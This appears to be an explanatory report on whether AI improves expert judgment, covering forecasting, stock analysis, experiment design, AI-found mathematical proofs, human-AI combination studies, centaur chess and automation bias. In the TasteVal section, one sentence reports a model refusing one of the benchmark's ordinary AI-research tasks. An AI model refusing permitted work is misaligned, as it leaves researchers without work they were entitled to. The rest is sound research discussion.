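Apart from the patent-lawyer trial, in which AI improved practising lawyers' drafts, most of this evidence comes from students. Schwarcz expects AI to help senior lawyers more than juniors because so much of a senior lawyer's job is judging other people's work. He would like to test this, but says he can't afford to pay 100 attorneys for three hours each.

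### Forecasters and stock analysts

Forecasters give probabilities for events such as a rise in interest rates. A common measure of their accuracy is the Brier score,

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores 0.04, and someone who gives it 50% scores 0.25. "Superforecasters" are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, so this is one of the few fields where researchers can identify the best performers without relying on job titles.

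In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people to answer six forecasting questions with an AI assistant. One assistant gave advice in the style of a superforecaster. Another was deliberately overconfident and ignored how often similar events had happened. The comparison group had a weaker model that would not give or discuss predictions. Both stronger assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% relative to that group.

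Oddly, bad advice helped about as much as good advice, although the good adviser helped more when the researchers left out one unusual question. Even so, the assistants may have helped partly by getting people to think about the questions for longer. The researchers found no consistent sign that weaker forecasters gained more, which counts against the idea that AI simply narrows the gap between weaker and stronger forecasters. Six questions are far too few to identify the best forecasters in the group, let alone measure how much they gained.

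For stock analysts, the main evidence comes from *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, by Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024). They built an AI analyst that predicted stock returns from company reports and economic data, and it beat most human analysts. The AI did better when there was a lot of clear information, while people did better when knowledge of the institution mattered, as with companies in financial distress. A model that combined the AI's information with the human analysts' forecasts was more accurate than the AI alone and made fewer extreme errors.

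The study shows that human analysts knew useful things the AI did not. But this is hybridization, because a computer combined the analysts' forecasts with the AI's after both had been made. The analysts never saw the AI's predictions, so we can't tell from this result whether they would have used them well. The study also found that analysts whose employers had invested in AI caught up with the AI once new kinds of data became available. This is closer to evidence of augmentation, though firms that invest in AI may differ in other ways.

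AI forecasters have improved greatly since these studies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark, including the leader, from Cassi AI, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. As recently as February 2026, the institute's expert panel expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters within the next few years, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

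Critics mostly question what parity on this benchmark means. Many of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the AI systems can see the market price, which is already a good forecast. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, so it was nearly copying them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) similarly found that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the market price. The two that came closest were a Cassi system and the superforecasters' median forecast.

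That finding weakens the case for the superforecasters as much as the case for AI. If neither can beat the market on these questions, a tie between them is weak evidence of which has better judgment where no market exists. Other comparisons have been less favourable to AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* includes results from the forecasting site Metaculus that show AI, as of May 2026, close to the combined forecast of the site's users but still well behind its professional forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on several earlier claims of parity because the models were tested on events that had already happened, and information about the outcomes may have leaked into the tests.

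The best AI systems are probably close to the best human forecasters on many questions. Good Judgment argues that the best forecasts will come from superforecasters working with AI. These comparisons score people and AI separately, so they don't test that claim.

### Testing analysts who are already excellent

A trial could recruit superforecasters who have stayed accurate over several years and divide them at random into two teams. Both teams would forecast the same future events. For each question, a coin flip would decide which team could use AI, while the other team spent the same amount of time without it. The AI would also forecast alone. The questions should have no market price to copy.

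The researchers should also calculate the simple average of the unaided team's forecast and the AI's. If superforecasters who discuss a question with the AI do no better than that average, the benefit comes from combining two forecasts, and the AI hasn't improved anyone's judgment.

The trial would need many questions, because even a large improvement in judgment changes the Brier score only slightly. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A team that says 60% can expect a score of 0.22, and a team that says 70% can expect 0.21. Whether the event happens changes either team's score by much more than that 0.01 difference. By the usual statistical standards, the trial would need about 660 independent questions like this one to detect the improvement reliably.

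For lawyers and consultants, the researchers would have to build the right answer into the task, as the BCG researchers did with the interview notes. Each case could contain several problems that experienced partners usually miss, including some that current AI also misses. Graders would count the problems each person found and subtract points for false alarms, giving no credit for fluent writing. If partners who had done well on earlier cases found more of the problems with AI than without it, their judgment would be better with AI. To show that they were adding something of their own, the partners would also have to find more problems than the AI did alone.

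## Scientists and mathematicians working with AI

Scientists try to find out things that nobody knows, so research is a good place to look for a rise in the ceiling of expert judgment. But few controlled trials have tested AI help on working scientists. Such trials are hard to run because a project can take years, and colleagues may disagree for a decade about whether it was worth doing. The best-known study of AI in an industrial laboratory turned out to be unusable. Mathematics provides much stronger evidence, because AI has settled questions that experts had failed to answer for decades.

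### The study that MIT disowned

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, posted a preprint about a US company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study*, the preprint reported that scientists with an AI tool discovered 44% more materials, and that patents rose 39% and new products 17%.

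The preprint also reported that top scientists gained the most. Their output supposedly almost doubled, while the bottom third gained little. Toner-Rodgers attributed the gap to judgment: the best scientists could tell which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing, and the others wasted time on false leads.

This was nearly ideal evidence for the extension view because it concerned real discoveries by professional scientists and described a specific task for expert judgment that AI had made more valuable. The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic all covered it, according to Futurism.

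In *Assuring an accurate research record* (May 2025), MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the preprint to be withdrawn. It did not say what its review had found, citing student privacy laws. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who are acknowledged in a footnote to the preprint, had reported concerns to MIT. They said nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion.

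MIT's announcement means that the most prominent measurement of top scientists' gains from AI can't be used as evidence, and that reviews and forecasts that relied on it have lost that support. It doesn't show that those gains are small. The explanation based on judgment is still plausible, and the Kenyan experiment with small-business owners fits it. But running a small business is very different from discovering materials, so for scientists the explanation is again a hypothesis.

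### Experts and AI choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared experts with AI models at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. Both were given the same eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as selecting the data for training a language model. The expert or model decided which experiments to run and described them in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it on a single chip and reported the results, so skill at coding made little difference. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever came first.

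The 24 experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the subject beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models. The main measure was

compute multiplier = computing time the best expert needed / computing time the model needed,

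where both times are for reaching the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score, Opus 5.5 would typically need about 17. Its attempts also cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The model refused to do one task, so its result comes from the other seven.

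The compute multiplier is closer to a measure of speed than of quality. Since December 2025, the leading models' multipliers have doubled about every three months, but the quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled only about every 15 months. The "best expert" on each task was the best of about three qualified people and may have been well below the top of the field.

TasteVal gave experts the coding agent but barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. It therefore shows that a model can outperform good researchers at this work, but not whether those researchers would improve with the model's help or could add anything to the model's work.

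The strongest experts first repeated the same experiment to measure how much the results varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment. A researcher working with it might keep it from counting chance variation as improvement, though a better prompt might do the same.

Participants could also check their progress with a quick, reliable score, which researchers at the frontier often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. The lower figure also probably understates how the model compares with the experts, who had access to the scoring method.

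TasteVal did not test the choice of problem, which may be where experienced scientists' judgment matters most. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. So the models seem to be worse at this, but the test could not have shown that they were better, because a model that correctly predicted which project would succeed would still lose marks whenever the researchers preferred the other one.

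### Three results that experts had not reached

Mathematicians at first gained mostly speed from AI. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, April 2026) described them discovering and proving results in a day that would once have taken weeks or months, though none was a major breakthrough. By that autumn, AI was settling some of the field's most famous open problems.

One was the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed. It states roughly that a certain problem about satisfying many constraints at once is extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is enough. It implies that, for a wide range of optimization problems, probably no fast method does even slightly better than a standard one.

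On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof whose idea came from one of its internal models. The proof checker Lean confirmed the argument. People had contributed the question and decades of earlier work on it, but probably little to the proof itself. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average amount of computing at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

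The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She called the new construction at the centre of the proof "some alien craziness" and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She had OpenAI's Astra model piece together the properties of one component from claims scattered through the text.

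Human experts were still making progress on Unique Games when OpenAI's AI produced the full proof. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of OpenAI's proof.

Experts took a larger part in the second case. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the cables joining a group of towns. On November 23, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds one without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. Computer scientists had sought such an algorithm for decades. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three credited the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, describing them as "entirely generated by AI". They verified,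 simplified and clarified the argument.

The third result concerns the invariant subspace problem. When a ball spins, its axis stays where it is. Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar is true of certain transformations in a Hilbert space, a version of ordinary space that can have infinitely many dimensions. The question was whether every such transformation maps some smaller part of the space, other than the single point at zero, into itself.

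On December 2, Anthropic released a counterexample showing that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. The argument takes five pages, according to Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026). An internal Claude model found the argument, and Anthropic researchers read it, confirmed it and improved the presentation. Lean then checked a formal version. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an outside check that rebuilt the formal proof separately and ran it through three different checking programs.

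### Accepting a proof nobody could have found

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. A person or an AI writes the theorem as a formal statement, then writes a proof in which each step follows from a rule or an earlier result. A small program called the kernel checks every step. It accepts any valid proof, whether the proof came from an insight or a million failed attempts, and even if no one understands why it works.

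People can accept proofs that they could not have found or read. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The formal proof has 17.4 million lines, which would take about 600 days to read at one line a second for eight hours a day.

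Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many primes. A correct formal statement is that for every number *n* there is a prime larger than *n*. If they accidentally leave out the requirement that the larger number be prime, Lean will accept a proof that *n* + 1 is larger than *n*, which is correct but has nothing to do with primes.

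Errors in real formal statements can be less obvious. Mathematicians already had counterexamples to the invariant subspace problem in Banach spaces, a broader class that includes Hilbert spaces. If the formal statement had allowed any Banach space, Lean could have accepted a proof of something already known. Go Check Yourself therefore unpacked every definition in the statement and confirmed that it was about Hilbert spaces.

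Leaving out the word "closed" would have been just as serious, because no counterexample could then exist. A closed subspace contains every point that its own points get arbitrarily close to. Without that requirement, if you take any nonzero vector and apply the transformation to it repeatedly, the finite linear combinations of the original vector and the results form a subspace that the transformation maps into itself. This subspace never fills the whole Hilbert space.

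People also have to check what a proof takes for granted. Lean lets authors mark a missing step with the word "sorry" and add their own assumptions. The audit of the invariant subspace proof found no missing steps and only Lean's three standard axioms. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians advising AI companies recommend that the companies formalize proofs as far as possible and state clearly when a formal proof relies on unformalized results.

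Checking that a statement is formulated correctly usually takes far less work than proving it, but it requires knowledge of the field. An expert can read a formal statement of the invariant subspace problem and notice that the word "closed" is missing, which someone who has never studied the subject would probably overlook. Even experts may find this check hard for a new theory with its own definitions, because they have no settled version of the statement to compare it with.

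Lean also can't show whether a result is important. It would accept a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis or of a trivial fact about large numbers. When a company releases hundreds of results in a day, people have to decide which ones deserve months of study. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), by 32 mathematicians, recommends using formal proof as a supplement to existing practice and says that authors are still responsible for their claims when a computer has checked them.

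### Whether mathematicians judge any better

These results clearly extended what is known in mathematics. They are much weaker evidence that AI raised the ceiling of human judgment, because the AI did most of the work that experts had been unable to do. None of the three cases included a comparison with the same people working without AI, but decades of failed attempts make it unlikely that they would have succeeded that autumn without it.

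Synergy is harder to establish, because Khanna, Putterman and Song's finished paper would have to be better than what GPT-6.2 Astra could have produced alone. It may well be, since they simplified and clarified the argument, but another prompt might have achieved the same. There are also signs that it doesn't matter much who prompts the model. On the day they posted their paper, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different, which had been a central conjecture since the late 1970s. Two companies with different models and staff would be unlikely to do this within hours of each other if success depended on a rare human insight.

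Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes a rule for giving credit that resembles a test for synergy. Evaluators would subtract everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and credit the human for the rest, such as the choice of problem, a decisive reformulation or a new concept. Under this rule, a paper's human share would shrink every time AI improved. The rule would also give no credit for what the mathematician learned by doing the work. The Harvard report instead recommends that departments value the expertise people gain from proving something independently, even when AI has already proved it.

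The best evidence that AI can improve mathematicians' own work comes from an earlier result. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and human mathematicians substantially improved on its result within weeks. *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (Aaronson) describes a counterexample to a different conjecture, for which people did almost all of the work but took their inspiration directly from the AI's proof.

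The AI supplied an idea that specialists had missed, and they then used it to solve problems of their own, as the extension view predicts. This also shows why understanding a proof matters. A mathematician who knows only that Lean accepted it can use the theorem but can't apply its method elsewhere. The advisers therefore recommend that AI companies pay for efforts to explain their results, and the Harvard report counts turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics as an important contribution.

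AI proofs can also correct experts' beliefs. Moshkovitz had never doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, although many of her colleagues had. OpenAI's model also solved a problem about building quantum computations that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected.

Researchers could test whether such surprises improve mathematicians' judgment. A random half of the mathematicians would spend several months studying AI-generated proofs, while the rest studied recent human ones. Then, before AI companies release new results, both groups would estimate, without using AI, how likely various open conjectures are to be true. Researchers would later calculate their Brier scores. If the first group predicted better, studying AI-generated proofs would have improved unaided judgment more than studying human ones. This would test only one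 part of mathematical judgment, but experts rely on that part when they decide what to try to prove.

### More results, but perhaps fewer topics

Higher output can come with a narrower range of questions. In a study of about 41 million papers in the natural sciences, published in Nature in 2026, Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't. But AI adoption was associated with a drop of nearly 5% in the range of topics that scientists studied. One likely reason is that AI works best on questions with plenty of data, so scientists who use it tend to study the same ones.

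The comparison was not a trial, so more productive scientists may have adopted AI sooner. Much of the AI in those papers was older machine learning, which has little in common with an agent that can prove a theorem. The study is therefore better evidence of how scientists have used AI than of how current models will affect research.

Jaffe and Sherburn looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. An AI reviewer found no structural element in them that was new to the literature, and most of the more efficient attempts combined published methods. But the experts' submissions contained no new elements either. Of these, 72% combined existing methods, 20% followed a standard recipe and 8% modified a known component. Forty hours of computing may be too little to reward invention. The Unique Games proof, with its strange new construction, is strong evidence that AI can produce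 original ideas in mathematics.

AI's successes in mathematics have come mostly from questions that people had already posed precisely, which suit AI because it is clear what would count as an answer. Erdős left thousands of these questions, and Quanta Magazine reports that they account for many of AI's best results. Mathematicians who spend their time developing concepts or working out what to ask have less to gain from AI that answers precise questions, and may find it harder to get attention when others publish so much.

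We can't yet tell from the published results how one-sided AI's abilities are, because companies mostly announce successes. The mathematicians recommend that companies state how they chose their problems and how many others of similar difficulty their models failed to solve. OpenAI published its October results with figures on the problems it had attempted. Similar figures broken down by field would show whether AI is making progress across mathematics or only in the parts where problems are easiest to state and check.

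Much also depends on what universities reward. The Harvard report notes that mathematicians have long won jobs and promotions mainly by proving theorems, and recommends that departments give more credit for new questions, conjectures and research directions. If they don't, young mathematicians will have a strong incentive to pick problems that AI can finish for them.

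## When a weaker human adds to a stronger AI

Mathematicians can use a proof checker to confirm that an AI's proof is valid, even when the AI is far better at mathematics than they are. Doctors, lawyers and forecasters usually have no such check when they need an answer, so they have to decide for themselves when to overrule the AI. People who are less accurate than an AI can still improve on it, but only if they are good at telling which of the two is right.

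### How often the person has to choose correctly

Suppose a question has two possible answers, such as whether a mole is cancerous. Let *h* be the person's accuracy when working alone and *a* the AI's. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so the cases the AI gets wrong are no harder for the person than any others. When the two agree, the person keeps the shared answer. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right.

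The AI is right and the person wrong in *a*(1 − *h*) of all cases, and the reverse is true in *h*(1 − *a*). Someone who always sided with the AI would therefore be right in this share of the disagreements:

*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)].

To beat the AI alone, the person has to settle more of them correctly than that. For a person who is right 80% of the time, the formula gives these results:

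| AI's accuracy | Cases where they disagree | Disagreements the person must get right | Accuracy if the person always chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 29% | More than 59% | 97% |
| 95% | 23% | More than 83% | 99% |
| 99% | 21% | More than 96% | 99.8% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*), because a perfect chooser fails only when the human and the AI are both wrong. So even when the AI is right 99% of the time, a much weaker person could in theory remove four fifths of the remaining errors.

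In practice that would be very hard. In 1,000 cases, this person and the AI would disagree about 206 times, and the person would be right in only eight. Even someone who spotted all eight would have to wrongly overrule the AI fewer than eight times in the other 198 to improve on the AI's accuracy. Believing their own answer doesn't help them decide when to overrule it, because they believed their answer in all 206. They need another clue, such as a fact the AI didn't have or experience of where it tends to fail.

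The person's and the AI's errors are rarely independent, because some cases, such as blurry scans, are hard for both. Suppose the AI is right in 95 of 100 cases. If errors were independent, the person would get four of the other five right, and always choosing the correct answer when the two disagree would give 99% accuracy. If those five cases are hard for people too, and the person gets only one right, the maximum falls to 96%. To beat the AI alone, the person would also have to settle more than 94% of disagreements correctly, up from 83%.

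### What 106 experiments found

The 2024 synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues is the broadest test of whether people manage this. It covers 370 effects from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

The combination of human and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). AI usually helped people, but an organization that cared only about the measured scores would have done better, on average, using only the stronger of the two.

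When people outperformed the AI, combining the two produced better results than either alone (*g* = 0.46). But when the AI outperformed people, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54).

In the experiment with fake hotel reviews, people with AI advice did worse than the AI alone, but they did better than it when the researchers used the same set-up for classifying pictures of birds. The AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On the hotel reviews, the formula implies that people needed to settle roughly 69% of the disagreements correctly to match the AI alone, if errors were independent, and they managed only about 60%.

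Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust an AI's answer. Another possible reason is that people tend to stick with their first answer, and in more than 95% of these systems a human made the final decision. This does little harm when the person is usually right, but much more when the AI is usually right and the person overrules it.

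The type of task mattered too. Combinations did worse than the better partner when people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), but did better on average when people created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). Only 34 effects came from creative tasks, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. A writer can supply the idea and leave the routine passages to the AI, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI both did the whole job. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

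These averages are a poor guide to how an individual expert would do with a current model, because the experiments are old and their results varied greatly. Participants ranged from crowdworkers to doctors, and few of the tasks tested the limits of what professionals can do. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs that researchers were more likely to publish studies in which AI helped people, so the gain of 0.64 may be too high. They found no such signs for the comparison with the human or AI alone, whichever did better.

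### Whether people can learn when to trust an AI

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn. The typical participant had one session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the synthesis included such feedback.

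The reanalysis estimates synergy at −0.17 without feedback and +0.12 with it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, from −0.31 without feedback to +0.30 with it. This makes sense, since an explanation is more useful to someone who has seen which kinds turn out to be wrong.

But the gain of 0.30 comes from just 24 effects and could also be zero. No experiment had randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways.

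Learning to trust a better AI is also not enough for synergy, because someone who only follows the AI can at best match it. In three experiments that recorded each answer, participants moved closer to a better-performing AI over time if they had useful information about its reliability. But to beat the AI, people have to learn where it fails, and an excellent AI makes few mistakes they can learn from.

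### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also go wrong when they and the AI agree. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. If one of them flags a patient, the patient has about a 6.5% chance of being ill. If both do, and they relied on different evidence, the chance is 83%. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) use this example in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* to show how much a second opinion can add.

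If the doctor and the AI always react to the same evidence, the AI's flag adds no information, and the chance is still 6.5%. But a doctor who treats the two flags as independent will believe it is 83%. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and Agarwal and colleagues found it among radiologists.

Amin and colleagues build a mathematical model of the problem. They treat knowledge as a pool of equally useful clues, some known to the person and some to the AI. The overlap, *s*, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If *K* is the amount of information available to everyone at the start, *P* the person's and *M* the machine's, then someone who ignores the overlap has an expected squared error of

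1/*T* + 2*sM*/*T*², where *T* = *K* + *P* + *M*.

The first term is the error if all the AI's clues were new to the person, and the second is the penalty for the overlap. The table below applies the model to a person who already has 45% of the AI's clues, with *K* and *P* both set to 1. Lower numbers are better.

| Who decides | AI has as many clues as the person | AI has twice as many |
|---|---|---|
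| Person alone | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| AI alone | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| Person with AI, ignoring the overlap | 0.433 | 0.363 |
| Person with AI, weighing its advice perfectly | 0.420 | 0.331 |

When a person and an AI have the same number of clues, the person using the AI does better than either alone, despite counting shared clues twice. When the AI has twice as many clues, the same person using it does worse than the AI alone, and even perfect reasoning would barely improve on the AI. For example, if the person has 100 clues, the AI has 200, and 90 are shared, the person can add only ten.

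If the person already has more than half of the AI's clues, a weak AI can make their judgment worse. When the overlap between their clues is very high, it is always best to rely only on whichever of the two has more information.

In the model, the more a person already knows, the less an AI's advice adds, even if the person uses it perfectly. Experts' knowledge may also overlap heavily with the AI's, because AI models learn from what experts have written, though a doctor who examines the patient has some clues that the AI lacks. Amin and colleagues recommend training AI to predict what people miss rather than repeat what they know.

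The model also predicts that as AI improves, it will eventually do better alone than with a human, provided that people keep ignoring the overlap and the AI keeps finding new clues. Someone who weighed the AI's advice perfectly would never do worse than the AI.

### Asking a second person

Another approach keeps the AI's answer from influencing the person. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a method in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

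The researchers applied this tie-break rule to ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 judgments on subjects such as skin cancer, colonoscopy images and faked videos. It beat showing people the AI's advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. In five of the datasets, the same people had judged cases with and without advice, so the researchers could group them by unaided accuracy. The rule beat AI advice by 8 points for the least accurate third, 3.2 for the middle third and 1.9 for the most accurate third.

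This happened because of how people handled disagreement. The AI was right and the first person wrong in 21% of all cases, and the reverse was true in 13%. People who saw the AI's advice switched to it in only 34% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and kept their answer in 80% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong. The second person sided with a correct AI 71% of the time, but with a correct first person only 47%.

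The AI alone was right in 21 of every 34 disagreements, so beating it meant settling more than about 62% of them correctly. People with advice settled about 52% correctly, and the tie-break method about 62%. By this rough comparison, the method seems to have roughly matched the AI on average, though it did better in some datasets and worse in others.

The AI was right in 77% of cases, and choosing the correct answer whenever either the AI or the first person had it would have raised that to about 90%. Their errors did overlap, though. People were right in about 73% of the cases the AI got right, but in only 57% of those it got wrong.

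As AI improves, a second person also stops being enough. With independent errors and two people of equal accuracy, the tie-break method beats the AI only if

*a*/(1 − *a*) < [*h*/(1 − *h*)]².

Two people who are each right 80% of the time can improve on an AI that is less than about 94% accurate. Improving on a more accurate AI would take more people or better evidence about which side is right. Overlapping errors would lower the 94% limit.

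The method also needs more labour than advice does, because a second person had to judge between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Compared with AI advice, high performers gained 5.6 points when this second person was also a high performer, but lost 2.9 points when it was a low performer. A hospital could therefore save its best diagnosticians for the disagreements. Sending people only the cases where the AI is unsure, as Jain and colleagues propose, would also save their time.

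Nobody in these datasets worked this way. The researchers combined answers that people had already given, and most of the AI systems were much weaker than those of late 2026.

### How chess players lost their advantage

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that became stronger than they were. In 1998, a year after losing to the computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov introduced a form of the game in which each player could consult a computer. Eight online "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 were open to any mix of people and chess programs (engines). Players called the mixed teams centaurs.

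Engines were already stronger than the best humans by then, but *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that centaurs still consistently took first place. Nickel, who directed the later tournament described in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014), is more guarded. He says the earlier results favoured centaurs, despite some spectacular successes by engines alone.

The evidence on move quality is also mixed. University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to compare 850 freestyle performances with about as many by computers from the same years. Freestyle teams had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the moves Stockfish 4 rated best. But the freestyle teams' errors were slightly larger on average than the computers' errors.

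By 2014 the advantage was small. After 18 of the 29 rounds in Nickel's tournament, centaurs had won 24 games against unaided engines, drawn 59 and lost 13. They had scored about 56% of the points, a lead that could be luck over 96 games. They had also played White more often, and 20 of their 24 wins came with White. They only broke even against a privately developed engine on very powerful hardware. Still, a centaur team won the tournament with 20.5 points from 29 games, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014).

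Nickel credits the centaurs with choosing better openings and long-term plans, and with comparing engines that disagreed. But they lost time operating the programs and made mistakes an engine would not. In one game, a player missed a winning attack because several engines rated it no better than a draw.

It is hard to say exactly when people stopped helping, because there were few later tournaments. Ozymandias (2019), a regular competitor, counts only three notable sponsored ones in the previous decade. In a 2013 post quoted in Capitalist Imperialist Pig's *Rise of the Machines....Again* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen suggested that people might no longer add anything in 90-minute games, though they still did when they had a day for each move. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reported that engines had been too strong for human help for years, and that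 a program now did the job people once had of choosing between engines.

Shoresh and Loewenstein reproduced this decline in a simulation. They paired a program that imitates a strong amateur with an engine of similar strength, and a third program chose which one to follow when they disagreed. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5, the imitation program averaged 0.40 alone against a common opponent, and the engine averaged 0.35. Together they averaged 0.54 when the chooser had learned from results when to follow each partner, but only 0.50 when the chooser was a very strong engine. For this pair, knowing the partners' strengths helped the chooser more than being excellent at chess.

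The researchers then replaced the engine with stronger ones. In the two most unequal pairs, neither chooser could improve on the engine alone. A near-perfect chooser, which could play out the consequences of each move in advance, still improved on it considerably. As in the formula, the weaker partner still offered good moves, but they had become too hard for the other two choosers to find.

Human skill lost value in stages. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) describes research by Krakowski and colleagues on chess tournaments with and without engines. Once engines were strong enough, ordinary chess ability predicted the winner less well, and skill at choosing and tuning engines mattered more. Skill at choosing between engines during a game eventually lost its value when a program took over that job.

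Chess is a hard test for people because the player and the engine see the same board. A doctor who notices that a patient is hiding something, or a lawyer who knows what a client can afford, has information that the AI lacks. Experts with such information should keep their advantage longer than chess players did, provided they can tell when the information matters.

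## Whether experts notice when the AI is wrong

An expert has to notice an AI's mistake before correcting it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, makes experts less likely to notice. Researchers call the result over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, traces the idea of automation bias to aviation research. It suggests that chatbots could make the problem worse, because fluent language can make an answer sound more certain than it should, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

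### Why people stop checking

Part of automation bias is a sensible way to save effort. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models a recruiter who can either accept an AI's recommendation or pay a cost to check it. In the model, checking always reveals the right answer, so the recruiter should check only if

chance that the AI is wrong > cost of checking,

where the cost is a fraction of the value of a correct decision. Suppose it is 0.1. If each recommendation has a 20% chance of being wrong, the recruiter checks them all and makes no mistakes. If a better AI lowers that chance to 8%, the recruiter stops checking and gets 92% right. The better AI has led to worse decisions, even though the recruiter behaved sensibly.

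Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each judged applicants' mathematical ability from 44 job applications, and the researcher could compare these judgments with real test scores. Some recruiters had no AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and they knew how accurate theirs was. Recruiters spent about 20 seconds on each application without AI, about the same with the 85% AI, and about 30 seconds with the 75% AI.

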